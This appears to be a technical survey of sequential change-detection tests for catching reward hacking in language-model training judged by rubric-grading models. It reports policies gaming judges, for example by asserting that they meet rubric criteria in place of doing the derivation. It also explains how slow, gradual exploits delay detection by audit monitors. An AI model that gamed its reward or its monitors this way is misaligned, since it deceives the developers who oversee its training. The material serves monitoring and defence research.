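# How quickly sequential tests detect gradual and sudden reward exploitation

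## Reward exploitation as a change in a stream of scores

Reward exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, occurs when a system in training raises its score without getting better at the task that the score should measure. It is an old concern in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and repeats what earns a reward. It has become a practical concern for language models because many of the tasks people want from them, such as medical advice, have no answer key. Developers therefore have a second language model, the judge, grade each output, and use the grades as the reward. The model in training, the policy, can then take advantage of any flaw in the grading through an exploit, which is any behaviour that raises the judge's score without raising true quality.

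Catching an exploit while it spreads requires detecting a change in a noisy sequence of scores. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection and have worked on it since the early days of industrial quality control. The classical results concern sudden changes. Some exploits are sudden, but others grow over hundreds of training steps.

### From grades to reward

The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For a question about the acidity of water, one criterion might give ten points for saying that the pH of pure water changes with temperature. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward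 from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, regardless of why the judge marked their criteria as met or unmet.

A judge may tend to believe answers that announce their own merits. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this exploit without having planted it. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution under a constraint, one of their policies described the derivation instead of giving it, called its own argument factual and its sections clearly labelled, and closed by declaring that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.000, and gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that contained actual formulas. By training step 600, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first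 policy's answers. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The exploit probably came from the policy's earlier training, in which it first learned by imitating a teacher model instructed to maximise the rubric score. The teacher may have mixed assurances of compliance with real content.

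Training can reinforce a pattern that exploits a flaw in the judge only if the policy sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get the pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 answers a step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. In each of the 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so had the highest exposure, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only 6. The researchers had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because only 19 of 174,760 answers from their unmodified policy showed any of them. Their result is therefore evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first, and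 much weaker evidence about how often exploits arise unprompted.

Exploits took hold only on hard prompts, and one reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts seven (own calculation from the formula of Lyu and colleagues). GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a lone successful exploit. Each reinforcement makes the exploit more frequent, so it earns more rewards.

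### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is scatter that averages to zero. Bias is what the judge systematically adds or subtracts for features irrelevant to the task, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Because bias depends on the text of the answer, its average can rise even when the judge's weights and instructions never change, if the policy writes more of what the judge overrates.

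They define reward hacking as a period in which average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe either directly in ordinary training, so their experiments inject a known bias into the judge. The definition leaves out any phase in which quality and bias rise together. That phase matters for monitoring because it may come first.

### Why the reward is a poor stream to test

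A rising reward does not distinguish exploitation from successful training, although it is the easiest signal to monitor because every training run already logs it. Suppose a policy's average score climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 over a few hundred steps. The reward curve would be identical whether quality rose by 0.10 with bias unchanged, meaning training worked, or bias rose by 0.10 with quality unchanged, meaning it failed. A test for upward drift would raise an alarm in both cases, and a test lenient enough to let real improvement pass would also miss an equally gradual exploit.

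Recorded runs show this confounding. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science rubrics, had a panel of three stronger models regrade the same answers, and found real improvement and exploitation occurring together. With a weak training judge, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation before it, while the panel's score peaked in mid-training, so the reward did not indicate when to stop. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's rose to 72%. The training reward therefore kept rising as the run moved from mostly real learning to exploitation.

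### The gap between judge and audit

The remedy is to subtract quality out. Draw a fresh output from the policy, obtain a trusted score for it, usually from a human (an audit label), and record the judge's score minus the audit label. Repeating this as training proceeds gives the gap stream. If the audit label equals true quality plus some error of its own, quality cancels:

gap = bias + judge noise − audit error

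The average gap need not start at zero. Most judges are somewhat generous or somewhat harsh, and a constant bias only moves the whole stream up or down. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only the change in the gap between their two judges, from 29 to 44 percentage points in the medical run, and not its size. Monitoring of deployed models already uses a similar subtraction. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's error rate from plentiful machine-made labels, then corrects the estimate by the average difference between true and machine-made labels on a small sample. Exploit detection uses this kind of difference as the signal rather than as a correction.

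The outputs have to be newly generated by the policy. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled items to detect changes in the judge. Such a set cannot reveal a policy that exploits an unchanged judge, because the texts in it never change.

Honest learning cancels out of the gap between the judge's score and the true score less completely than the formula suggests. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 20% of unmet criteria and overlooks 5% of met ones. If the policy's answers meet 40% of the criteria, the average score is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10. If honest learning raises the share met to 60%, the score rises to 0.65 and the gap shrinks to 0.05, because fewer unmet criteria remain for the judge to credit by mistake (own calculation, with invented error rates). An exploit that added 0.05 to the gap over the same period would leave the gap stream flat, so honest learning can still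 hide an exploit. In this example, honest learning alone pushes the stream down and would not set off a test for upward movement. Audit labels can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues concede that a divergence between two judges cannot rule out the possibility that the trusted judge's errors change along with the policy. The same is true of human raters if the exploit also persuades them.

The greater limitation is the cost of human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working audit of a deployed judge in which at least three people rate each of about 300 outputs a week. A training run the size of Lyu and colleagues' has 300 steps of 256 answers, or 76,800 answers in total, so 300 labels would cover one answer per step.

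### Jumps and ramps

Whether a shift in the average gap is large depends on how much individual gaps vary, so it helps to measure shifts in noise units. One noise unit, σ, is the standard deviation of a single observation. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.10 in the average gap is half a noise unit.

In a jump, the mean of the stream shifts at once by δ noise units and stays at the new level. In a ramp, the mean moves a further β noise units from its old level with each observation. The series below start with a mean of zero, and the change begins at observation 4. The jump has δ = 1, the ramp has β = 0.2, and both have the same noise.

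| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump, observed | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Ramp, mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ramp, observed | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The self-praise case shows roughly what these numbers mean in training. Regrading lowered the average score by 0.426 when 75.2% of answers carried the flagged language, or about 0.57 per flagged answer. With a noise unit of 0.20, each additional percentage point of answers with the exploit would raise the mean gap by about 0.03 noise units. An exploit that rose from 0% to 35% of answers between two audit labels would be a jump of one noise unit, and one that gained a percentage point per label would be a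 ramp with β = 0.03 (own calculation; it assumes the noise unit and treats the stricter regrading as an audit label). The constant σ is also a simplification, because a mix of answers with and without the exploit adds its own scatter. At 35%, the standard deviation in this example would grow from 0.20 to about 0.34.

Because β measures growth per observation, it depends on the audit rate as well as the policy. Doubling the number of labels per training step halves β and doubles the number of observations. A very sparse audit can therefore make a gradual exploit look almost like a jump.

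### Alarms, delays and evidence

A test for change is a stopping rule. After each observation it either raises an alarm or continues, based only on the observations so far. An alarm before any change is a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the time of the change is unknown and has no probability distribution. The theory therefore uses the false-alarm interval γ, the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Its natural logarithm, b, appears in many formulas. For γ = 1,000, b is about 6.9, and at 300 labels a week such a test would raise a false alarm roughly every three weeks. The detection delay is the number of observations between the start of the change and the alarm. On a ramp, the delay starts when the mean begins to move, although the first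 few observations after that look almost exactly like the old ones.

A shorter detection delay comes with more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a jump of 0.1 noise units at observation 500, far too small to see in a plot. They apply CUSUM, a running sum of evidence that restarts whenever it falls below zero. With an alarm threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 observations after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. One simulated path is weak evidence about the average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee used a different test on a jump of the same size and needed around 500 observations to detect it.

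The evidence in such sums is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how probable an observation is after the change divided by how probable it is before. For normally distributed observations x, in noise units, with mean 0 before the change and δ after it, the ratio works out as

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δx − δ²/2

Before the change, x averages 0, so ℓ averages −δ²/2 and the sum tends to fall. After the change, x averages δ, so ℓ averages δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2 and the sum tends to rise. The average gain per observation after the change, δ²/2, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. In the jump series above, with δ = 1, the first three observations contribute a total of −1.5, and the last seven contribute 3.3, compared with an expected 3.5.

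The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so small changes are disproportionately hard to detect. A jump of 1 noise unit yields an average divergence of 0.5 per observation, a jump of 0.5 yields 0.125, and a jump of 0.1 yields only 0.005. During a ramp, the divergence starts near zero and rises as the shift grows, so a monitor with few labels may use most of them on observations that carry almost no information.

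Scarce labels also add delay. If an auditor labels one output in every hundred, a change that begins just after a label goes unobserved for the next 99 outputs. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that no labelling schedule that relies on past labels alone can avoid this wait in the worst case. A slow exploit does less damage per step, which gives the monitor more time, but it also gives the monitor less evidence. A test has practical power only if its alarm comes before the training run ends or the harm passes a stated limit. How slowly can an exploit grow and still be caught in time by a test with a given audit budget?

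## Theory for sudden jumps: Lorden, Pollak and the likelihood ratio tests

For a jump of known size, statisticians know the best possible test and can calculate how long it takes to detect the jump. When the size is unknown, a test that searches over possible sizes does almost as well for large jumps but considerably worse for small ones.

### A running sum that restarts at zero

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. The test updates its restarting sum of log-likelihood ratios ℓ with each observation:

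W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W_0 = 0

The test raises an alarm when W first reaches a threshold h. For a jump of δ = 1, the ratio is ℓ(x) = x − 0.5, so observations above 0.5 raise the total and observations below 0.5 lower it. The table shows W for the earlier jump series, in which the change begins at observation 4. The bottom row gives R, the statistic of the rival Shiryaev-Roberts test.

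| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| ℓ(x) | −0.1 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| CUSUM, W | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts, R | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 57.5 | 117.9 |

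With h = 3, CUSUM raises an alarm at observation 10, the seventh after the change. A plain sum without restarts would have fallen to −1.7 by observation 2 and reached only 1.8 by observation 10. When a stream runs longer before the change, a plain sum falls further and the restart matters more.

Restarting also effectively searches over possible start times. W_n is the largest total from any unbroken run of observations ending at n, or zero if every such total is negative. The most recent restart therefore marks the most likely start of the change. In the table, that is observation 3, one observation before the actual change.

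The Shiryaev-Roberts test adds up the evidence for all start times, where CUSUM keeps only the best. Its statistic is the sum of the likelihood ratios for every possible start, and it too needs only the previous value and the new observation:

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) · e^ℓ(x_n), starting from R_0 = 0

W is a logarithm and R is not, so a fair comparison sets their thresholds to give both tests the same false-alarm interval. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) computes the thresholds for a range of intervals. By interpolation, a CUSUM threshold of 3 and a Shiryaev-Roberts threshold of about 65 both correspond to a γ of about 117 (own calculation). With these thresholds, both tests raise the alarm at observation 10.

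### Two definitions of the worst delay

No test has the shortest mean delay for every possible time of change. For example, a lower threshold around observation 50 would speed up the detection of changes there, but the threshold would have to be higher elsewhere to offset the extra false alarms. Theorists therefore compare tests whose false-alarm interval is at least γ by their worst-case mean delay, which they define in two ways. Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the last observation before the change.

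- Lorden's criterion is the largest value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν] over all ν and all possible past observations x₁, …, x_ν. The plus sign means that a negative delay counts as zero.
- Pollak's criterion is the largest value of E[T − ν | T > ν] over all ν.

Lorden's and Pollak's criteria differ in how they treat the data before the change. Suppose h = 3. If the change comes just after observation 7 in the table, W is already 2.4 and the new observations need to add only 0.6. If it comes just after observation 2, W is zero and they need to add all 3. Lorden's criterion uses the delay under the least favourable past, while Pollak's averages the delay over all pasts that have not yet led to an alarm, so Pollak's delay is never longer than Lorden's.

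Veeravalli and Banerjee report Moustakides's interpretation of Lorden's and Pollak's criteria, in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. Lorden's criterion gives the worst delay when the adversary can watch the observations, and Pollak's gives it when the adversary knows only how the test performs on average. Pollak's criterion seems to fit an audited training run better as long as the audit labels don't influence training, because the start of an exploit then cannot depend on them. Once developers use the labels to correct the judge or adjust the reward, the start can depend on them, so Lorden's criterion is the safer choice.

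The two criteria give the same worst-case delay for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. Both statistics start at zero, their lowest possible value, so a change at the first observation is the worst case under either criterion. This makes the worst-case delay easy to simulate.

### Why the delay is about b divided by the divergence

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, established the basic limit. Write D for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For any test with a false-alarm interval of at least γ,

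worst mean delay ≥ (b / D) · (1 + a term that vanishes as γ grows)

CUSUM with threshold h = b attains this limit. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of Lorden's work, sets out his argument. It starts with a test that looks only for a change at its own first observation and whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. A fresh copy of this test starts at every new observation, and the combined test stops as soon as any copy raises an alarm. Lorden proved that the combined test has a false-alarm interval of at least 1/α and that, if the change is there from the start, the combined test is on average no slower than a single copy.

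CUSUM is a combination of this kind. Each copy adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and raises an alarm when the sum reaches h. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio has a mean of 1, so its chance of ever reaching e^h is at most e^−h. Setting h = b makes that bound 1/γ, which guarantees the required interval.

The delay follows from Wald's identity, which equates the mean of a sum at the moment of stopping with the mean number of terms times the mean of one term. At the alarm the sum is slightly above b, and each observation after the change adds D on average. The mean number of observations is therefore about b/D. For a normal mean that jumps by δ noise units, D = δ²/2, and

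delay ≈ 2b/δ²

Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch a later proof by Lai that no test can do better. Suppose a test usually raised its alarm well before b/D observations. The evidence at that point would usually total some V well below b. Data with evidence V are only e^V times as probable after a change as without one. The same data would therefore also set off the test in unchanged streams, often enough to bring its false-alarm interval below γ.

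Lorden's first-order result shows that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows, but the two delays could still differ by many observations. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided that the threshold makes the false-alarm interval exactly γ.

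Under Pollak's criterion the results are nearly as strong. The Shiryaev-Roberts test has a delay within a constant of the best possible, however large γ becomes. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, presented a version whose delay gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as γ grows. It draws the starting value R₀ at random from a particular distribution, which is hard to compute. Later work achieved the same result with a well-chosen fixed R₀.

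### Predicted and exact delays

For γ = 10,000, b is 9.21, and the 2b/δ² law predicts delays of about 18, 74 and 1,842 observations for jumps of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 noise units. Moustakides and colleagues calculated the actual worst-case mean delays by solving integral equations numerically and spot-checked them by simulation.

| Jump δ | 2b/δ² | CUSUM, exact | Shiryaev-Roberts, exact | CUSUM threshold h |
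|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 7.36 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 6.56 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 | 684 | 3.89 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 0.85 |

The law overstates the delay by about a quarter for the largest jump and by a factor of three for a jump of 0.1. Most of the error comes from the threshold. Setting h = b guarantees the required false-alarm interval, but a much lower threshold is enough, especially for small jumps. For a jump of 0.1, the threshold actually needed is 3.89, which lowers the estimate 2h/δ² to 778. The rest of the error arises because CUSUM also restarts after the change, and each restart discards a run of unlucky observations.

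A more accurate pair of formulas treats the sum as a path that moves continuously:

γ ≈ (2/δ²)(e^h − h − 1) and delay ≈ (2/δ²)(h − 1 + e^−h)

For γ = 10,000 they give delays of 15.0, 49.1, 605 and 5,640, all within 2% of the exact values (own calculation). They also show what a "large" γ means in the theorems. The natural unit of time for a jump of size δ is 2/δ² observations, and the 2b/δ² law holds only when γ contains a great many of these units. A γ of 10,000 contains 5,000 units for a jump of 1, 50 for a jump of 0.1 and half a unit for a jump of 0.01.

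The size of the jump affects the detection delay much more than the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. CUSUM is faster in the worst case, as Moustakides's theorem implies. Shiryaev-Roberts is faster if the change comes after a long series of false alarms and restarts, with a mean delay of 516 observations for a jump of 0.1, compared with 531 for CUSUM.

The waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, as Xie and colleagues note. In a training run with 300 audit labels, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about 3% with γ = 10,000, compared with 26% with γ = 1,000 (own calculation). A jump of 0.5 would take about 49 labels to detect, a sixth of the run, while a jump of 0.1 would take 605, twice as many as the run has. With the figures assumed earlier for the self-praise exploit, these jumps correspond to sudden rises of about 18 and 3.5 percentage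 points in the share of answers with the exploit.

### When the size of the jump is unknown

CUSUM requires the designer to choose a value of δ without knowing how much an exploit will shift the gap. If the designer assumes δ₁ and the true jump is δ, each observation after the change adds δ₁(δ − δ₁/2) to the sum on average. This is negative whenever the true jump is less than half the assumed one. The sum then tends to fall despite the change, and only a chance run of high observations can set off the alarm.

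The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the size from the data. Consider the most recent m observations, and let S be their sum. Their total log-likelihood ratio for a jump of size δ is δS − mδ²/2. It is largest when δ equals the average S/m, where its value is S²/(2m). The test calculates this quantity for every possible start time and keeps the largest:

G_n = max over m of S²/(2m)

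It raises an alarm when G_n reaches a threshold. It ignores negative sums so that it looks only for upward jumps. At observation 10 in the table above, the best fit starts the jump at observation 3, and the eight observations from 3 to 10 add up to 7.5. The estimated jump is 0.94 and G is 3.52, almost the same as the 3.5 from CUSUM with the correct δ.

Searching over sizes raises the threshold, because noise also gets the benefit of the best fit. G is always at least as large as W for any assumed δ, so at the same threshold the GLR test has at least as many false alarms. Lorden proved that a single copy of the test, searching for jumps down to some minimum size, ever raises a false alarm with probability at most

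e^−h · (1 + h/D_min)

where D_min is the divergence for the smallest jump in the search. To guarantee γ = 10,000 with a minimum of 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 17.4 instead of 9.21 (own calculation). Bartroff and Tartakovsky call this bound usually overly pessimistic. They give an approximation in which the false-alarm probability is proportional to √h · e^−h, which allows a lower threshold but does not guarantee the interval.

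A similar approximation for normal observations gives a threshold of about 8.9 for an upward GLR test with γ = 10,000. The next table shows the delays of this test and of CUSUM with right and wrong assumptions about the size of the change. The column for the correct size comes from Moustakides and colleagues, and I calculated the other delays. All the delays assume normal, independent observations and a change at the start.

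| True jump | CUSUM, correct size | CUSUM, designed for 1 | CUSUM, designed for 0.1 | GLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 42 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 73 | 87 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 2,800 | 605 | 1,500 |

The GLR test is never the fastest, but it avoids the worst failures. Compared with a CUSUM designed for the actual jump size, it takes only about two more observations to detect a jump of 1, but more than twice as long to detect a jump of 0.1. The gap is larger for the smaller jump because a CUSUM designed for 0.1 can use a threshold of 3.89, while the GLR test must use about 8.9 whatever the size.

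Lorden proved that the GLR test is still optimal to first order, attaining the limit b/D for every jump size at once. No other test can improve on this first-order rate at any size, even with the size known in advance. But the guarantee covers only the ratio of the delay to the limit as γ grows without bound, so it is compatible with a delay of 1,500 where 605 is possible.

*Sequential change-point detection via online convex optimization* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2017) gives a more precise result for a related family of tests, which replace the best-fitting size with an estimate updated after each observation. The upper bound on their delay is b/D plus a term proportional to log(b)/D. The paper describes the loss relative to the best test as usually small, because the logarithm of b is only 2.44 even for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The loss is small when measured in evidence, but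 the number of extra observations is the loss divided by D, so for a jump of 0.1 each extra unit of evidence requires 200 more observations.

The GLR test also requires more computation than CUSUM because it has no simple recursion and must compare all start times again after each observation. Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, use an algorithm called FOCuS, which discards start times that can no longer affect the result. This makes the computation at observation t proportional to log t instead of t. For a few hundred human labels, even the slower version takes very little computation.

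### What the theorems assume

These results assume that the distribution before the change is known. Kartzman and colleagues defend this assumption because data from before the change are usually abundant, but human audit labels are not. A baseline average from 300 labels has a standard error of 0.058 noise units. If the estimate is too low by that amount, an unchanged stream looks as though it has already jumped by 0.058. The false-alarm interval then drops from 10,000 to about 4,800 for a CUSUM designed for a jump of 1, and to about 1,300 for one designed for a jump of 0.1 (own calculation). The tests most sensitive to small changes are therefore also the most sensitive to errors in the baseline. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, studies this problem by fixing the acceptable delay for one given distribution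 after the change and minimising the frequency of false alarms, which reverses the usual approach.

The basic theorems also require independent observations. Audit labels may violate this if one rater scores many outputs in a row or if neighbouring outputs answer similar prompts. If each gap has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before it, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the variance of long sums rises by half. The false-alarm interval of a CUSUM designed for a jump of 1 then drops from 10,000 to roughly 1,000 (own calculation). Lai extended the theory to dependent data by conditioning each likelihood ratio on the earlier observations. The delay is still about b divided by the average evidence per observation, but the designer has to know the form of the dependence.

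Finally, the 2b/δ² law assumes that the distribution stays constant after the change, so each new observation adds the same amount of evidence on average. On a ramp, the average evidence per observation keeps growing.

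## Theory for gradual ramps: how evidence accumulates when the change keeps growing

On a ramp, the evidence per observation keeps growing, so the theory uses the running total of the divergence to find the delay. The formula b/D does not work here because it assumes a single, constant divergence D.

### Delay as the inverse of a growth function

Let g(n) be the total Kullback-Leibler divergence of the first n observations after the change. It is the evidence that a test would gather on average if it knew when the change began and what shape it had. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, call g the growth function. They prove that, as the false-alarm interval γ grows, the shortest possible worst-case mean delay is

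delay ≈ g⁻¹(b)

which is the number of observations at which g reaches b. The result holds under both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria. For a jump, g(n) = nD, and the formula reduces to b/D.

The theorem requires g to grow fast enough that log g⁻¹(x) becomes negligible compared with x as x grows. Jumps and changes that keep growing satisfy this, but changes that fade away may not. If the divergence of the nth observation shrinks like 1/n, the total grows only like log n. Then g⁻¹(b) is e^b, which equals γ, so a real alarm would take as long to arrive as a false one. A change that fades more slowly is still detectable, but it takes longer to detect than a constant one. If a shift starts at one noise unit and shrinks in proportion to n^−0.2, the predicted delay for γ = 10,000 is about 55 observations, compared with 18 for a shift that stays constant (own calculation from the formula of Liang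 and colleagues).

The proof that no test can do better extends Lai's argument for jumps. It must cover a stretch of observations about as long as the delay, and the chance of a false alarm in that stretch grows with its length. The condition on g keeps the stretch short compared with any power of γ.

A version of CUSUM attains the limit. For every possible start k, it totals the log-likelihood ratios of a change that began at k and has been growing since. It raises an alarm when the largest total reaches b. Brucks, Banerjee and Mishra (2023), in *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object*, study this test for sensors that watch for debris near satellites. They note that Lai's theory does not cover it directly, because the likelihood of an observation now depends on how long ago the supposed change began. To prove that a threshold of b still guarantees the false-alarm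 interval, they add up the likelihood ratios for all possible starts, as the Shiryaev-Roberts test does. While nothing has changed, each new observation raises the expected sum by exactly 1, so the sum needs at least γ observations on average to reach γ. The largest single term never exceeds the sum, so it cannot reach γ any sooner.

The result for ramps predates the general theorem. Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, proved it for normal observations when g grows like a power of n. A linear ramp corresponds to the third power and a jump to the first. Their proof doesn't cover exponential growth, but Liang and colleagues do. The literature is thin and poorly connected. Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003), in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, found "virtually no literature" on detecting gradual change sequentially. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic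 Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, still described that paper as the first on the subject.

### The cube-root law

At the nth observation of a linear ramp, the mean has moved by βn noise units, so the divergence is β²n²/2. The total is

g(n) = (β²/2)(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ β²n³/6

and setting it equal to b gives

delay ≈ (6b/β²)^(1/3)

The first half of the detection delay supplies only an eighth of the evidence, and the last fifth supplies almost half.

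The next table applies the law to γ = 10,000, for which b is 9.21. The height at alarm, βn, is how far the mean has moved by then. The total excess, βn²/2, is the sum of the increases in the judge's scores on the outputs observed up to the alarm (own calculation). Both are in noise units.

| Slope β | Delay | Height at alarm | Total excess before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 | 34 |
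| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 | 73 |
| 0.0001 | 1,768 | 0.18 | 156 |

A ramp that is ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect. When the test detects it, the slower ramp has reached less than half the height of the faster one but has accumulated 2.2 times as much excess reward. Slow ramps are therefore less harmful if harm is measured by the state of the policy at the alarm, but more harmful if it is measured by the total undeserved reward up to that point. That total grows without limit as β falls.

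Because of the cube root, the delay is less sensitive to the false-alarm interval on a ramp than on a jump. Raising γ from 1,000 to 10,000 lengthens the predicted delay by a third for a jump but by only 10% for a ramp. The delay on a ramp also varies less from run to run. Its standard deviation is roughly 16% of the mean, compared with 47% on a jump (own calculation for γ = 10,000), because evidence on a ramp accumulates faster as the change grows, reaching three times its average rate by the time of the alarm.

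### How well the law matches simulations

*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) derives a matching upper bound on the delay of a test that monitors many sensors, an unknown subset of which begins to drift. With a single sensor, the bound is the cube-root law with the test's threshold in place of b. In the paper's simulations, with 30 of 100 sensors drifting, the bound approximated the actual delay well.

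Another of their experiments allows a direct check of the exponent, because it simulated the delays for five slopes, with 10 of 100 sensors drifting and γ = 5,000. The last row of the table uses the law to scale the simulated delay at a slope of 0.01 to the other slopes (own calculation).

| Slope per sensor | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated delay | 54.2 | 26.2 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
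| Scaled by the law | 54.2 | 26.0 | 18.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |

The agreement is within 2% over a ninefold range of slopes, but the bound is somewhat too high in absolute terms. It gives about 61 observations for the slowest ramp and about 14 for the fastest (own calculation, assuming the same test settings as in their other experiments).

*Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (Hüselitz, Li and Munk, 2025) reports simulations for a single stream. The test estimates the baseline from earlier data, then applies rising weights to a recent window of observations. I compare its delays with the law below. The window lengths and the amount of baseline data differ somewhat between rows.

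| Slope β | Law, γ = 1,000 | Simulated | Law, γ = 5,000 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 47 | 42 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 60 | – | – |

For the steepest ramp, the test is slower than the law predicts, probably because its window of 20 to 29 observations is much longer than the delay and dilutes the signal. For the shallowest, the law overstates the delay by about a quarter, probably because a threshold below b is often enough, as with small jumps. This matters less on a ramp, where halving the threshold shortens the delay by only 21%. None of these simulations covers a single stream with a slope below 0.01, so the figures of 381 and 1,768 rest on the theory alone.

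Hüselitz and colleagues also prove the exponent in a different way. They fix the length of the monitoring period and let the number of observations in it, n, increase. As a share of the period, the error in the alarm time shrinks like log(n)/n for a jump but only like (log(n)/n)^(1/3) for a change of slope, and no online test can improve on either rate. The cube-root law implies the same exponent for a ramp, because fitting more observations into a fixed period makes the slope per observation smaller. Halving the delay in real time takes roughly twice as many observations for a jump and eight times as many for a ramp. Even after all the data have been collected, the error in the best estimate of when a ramp began shrinks only like (1/n)^(1/3), so the slow rate comes from the data rather than from having to decide early.

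### A filter with the shape of the ramp

Since nobody knows the slope of an exploit in advance, a practical test has to estimate it. Number the observations from a supposed start as x₁, …, x_m, and let

W = 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + m·x_m and A = 1² + 2² + … + m²

The total log-likelihood ratio for a ramp of slope β is βW − β²A/2. It is largest when β = W/A, where it equals W²/(2A). The GLR test for ramps uses this maximum in place of S²/(2m) and otherwise works like the one for jumps.

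Cao and colleagues describe W as a matched filter, a set of weights with the same shape as the signal. Here the weights rise linearly from the supposed start of the change to the present, so the newest observations count most. The GLR test for jumps gives all observations since that start equal weight.

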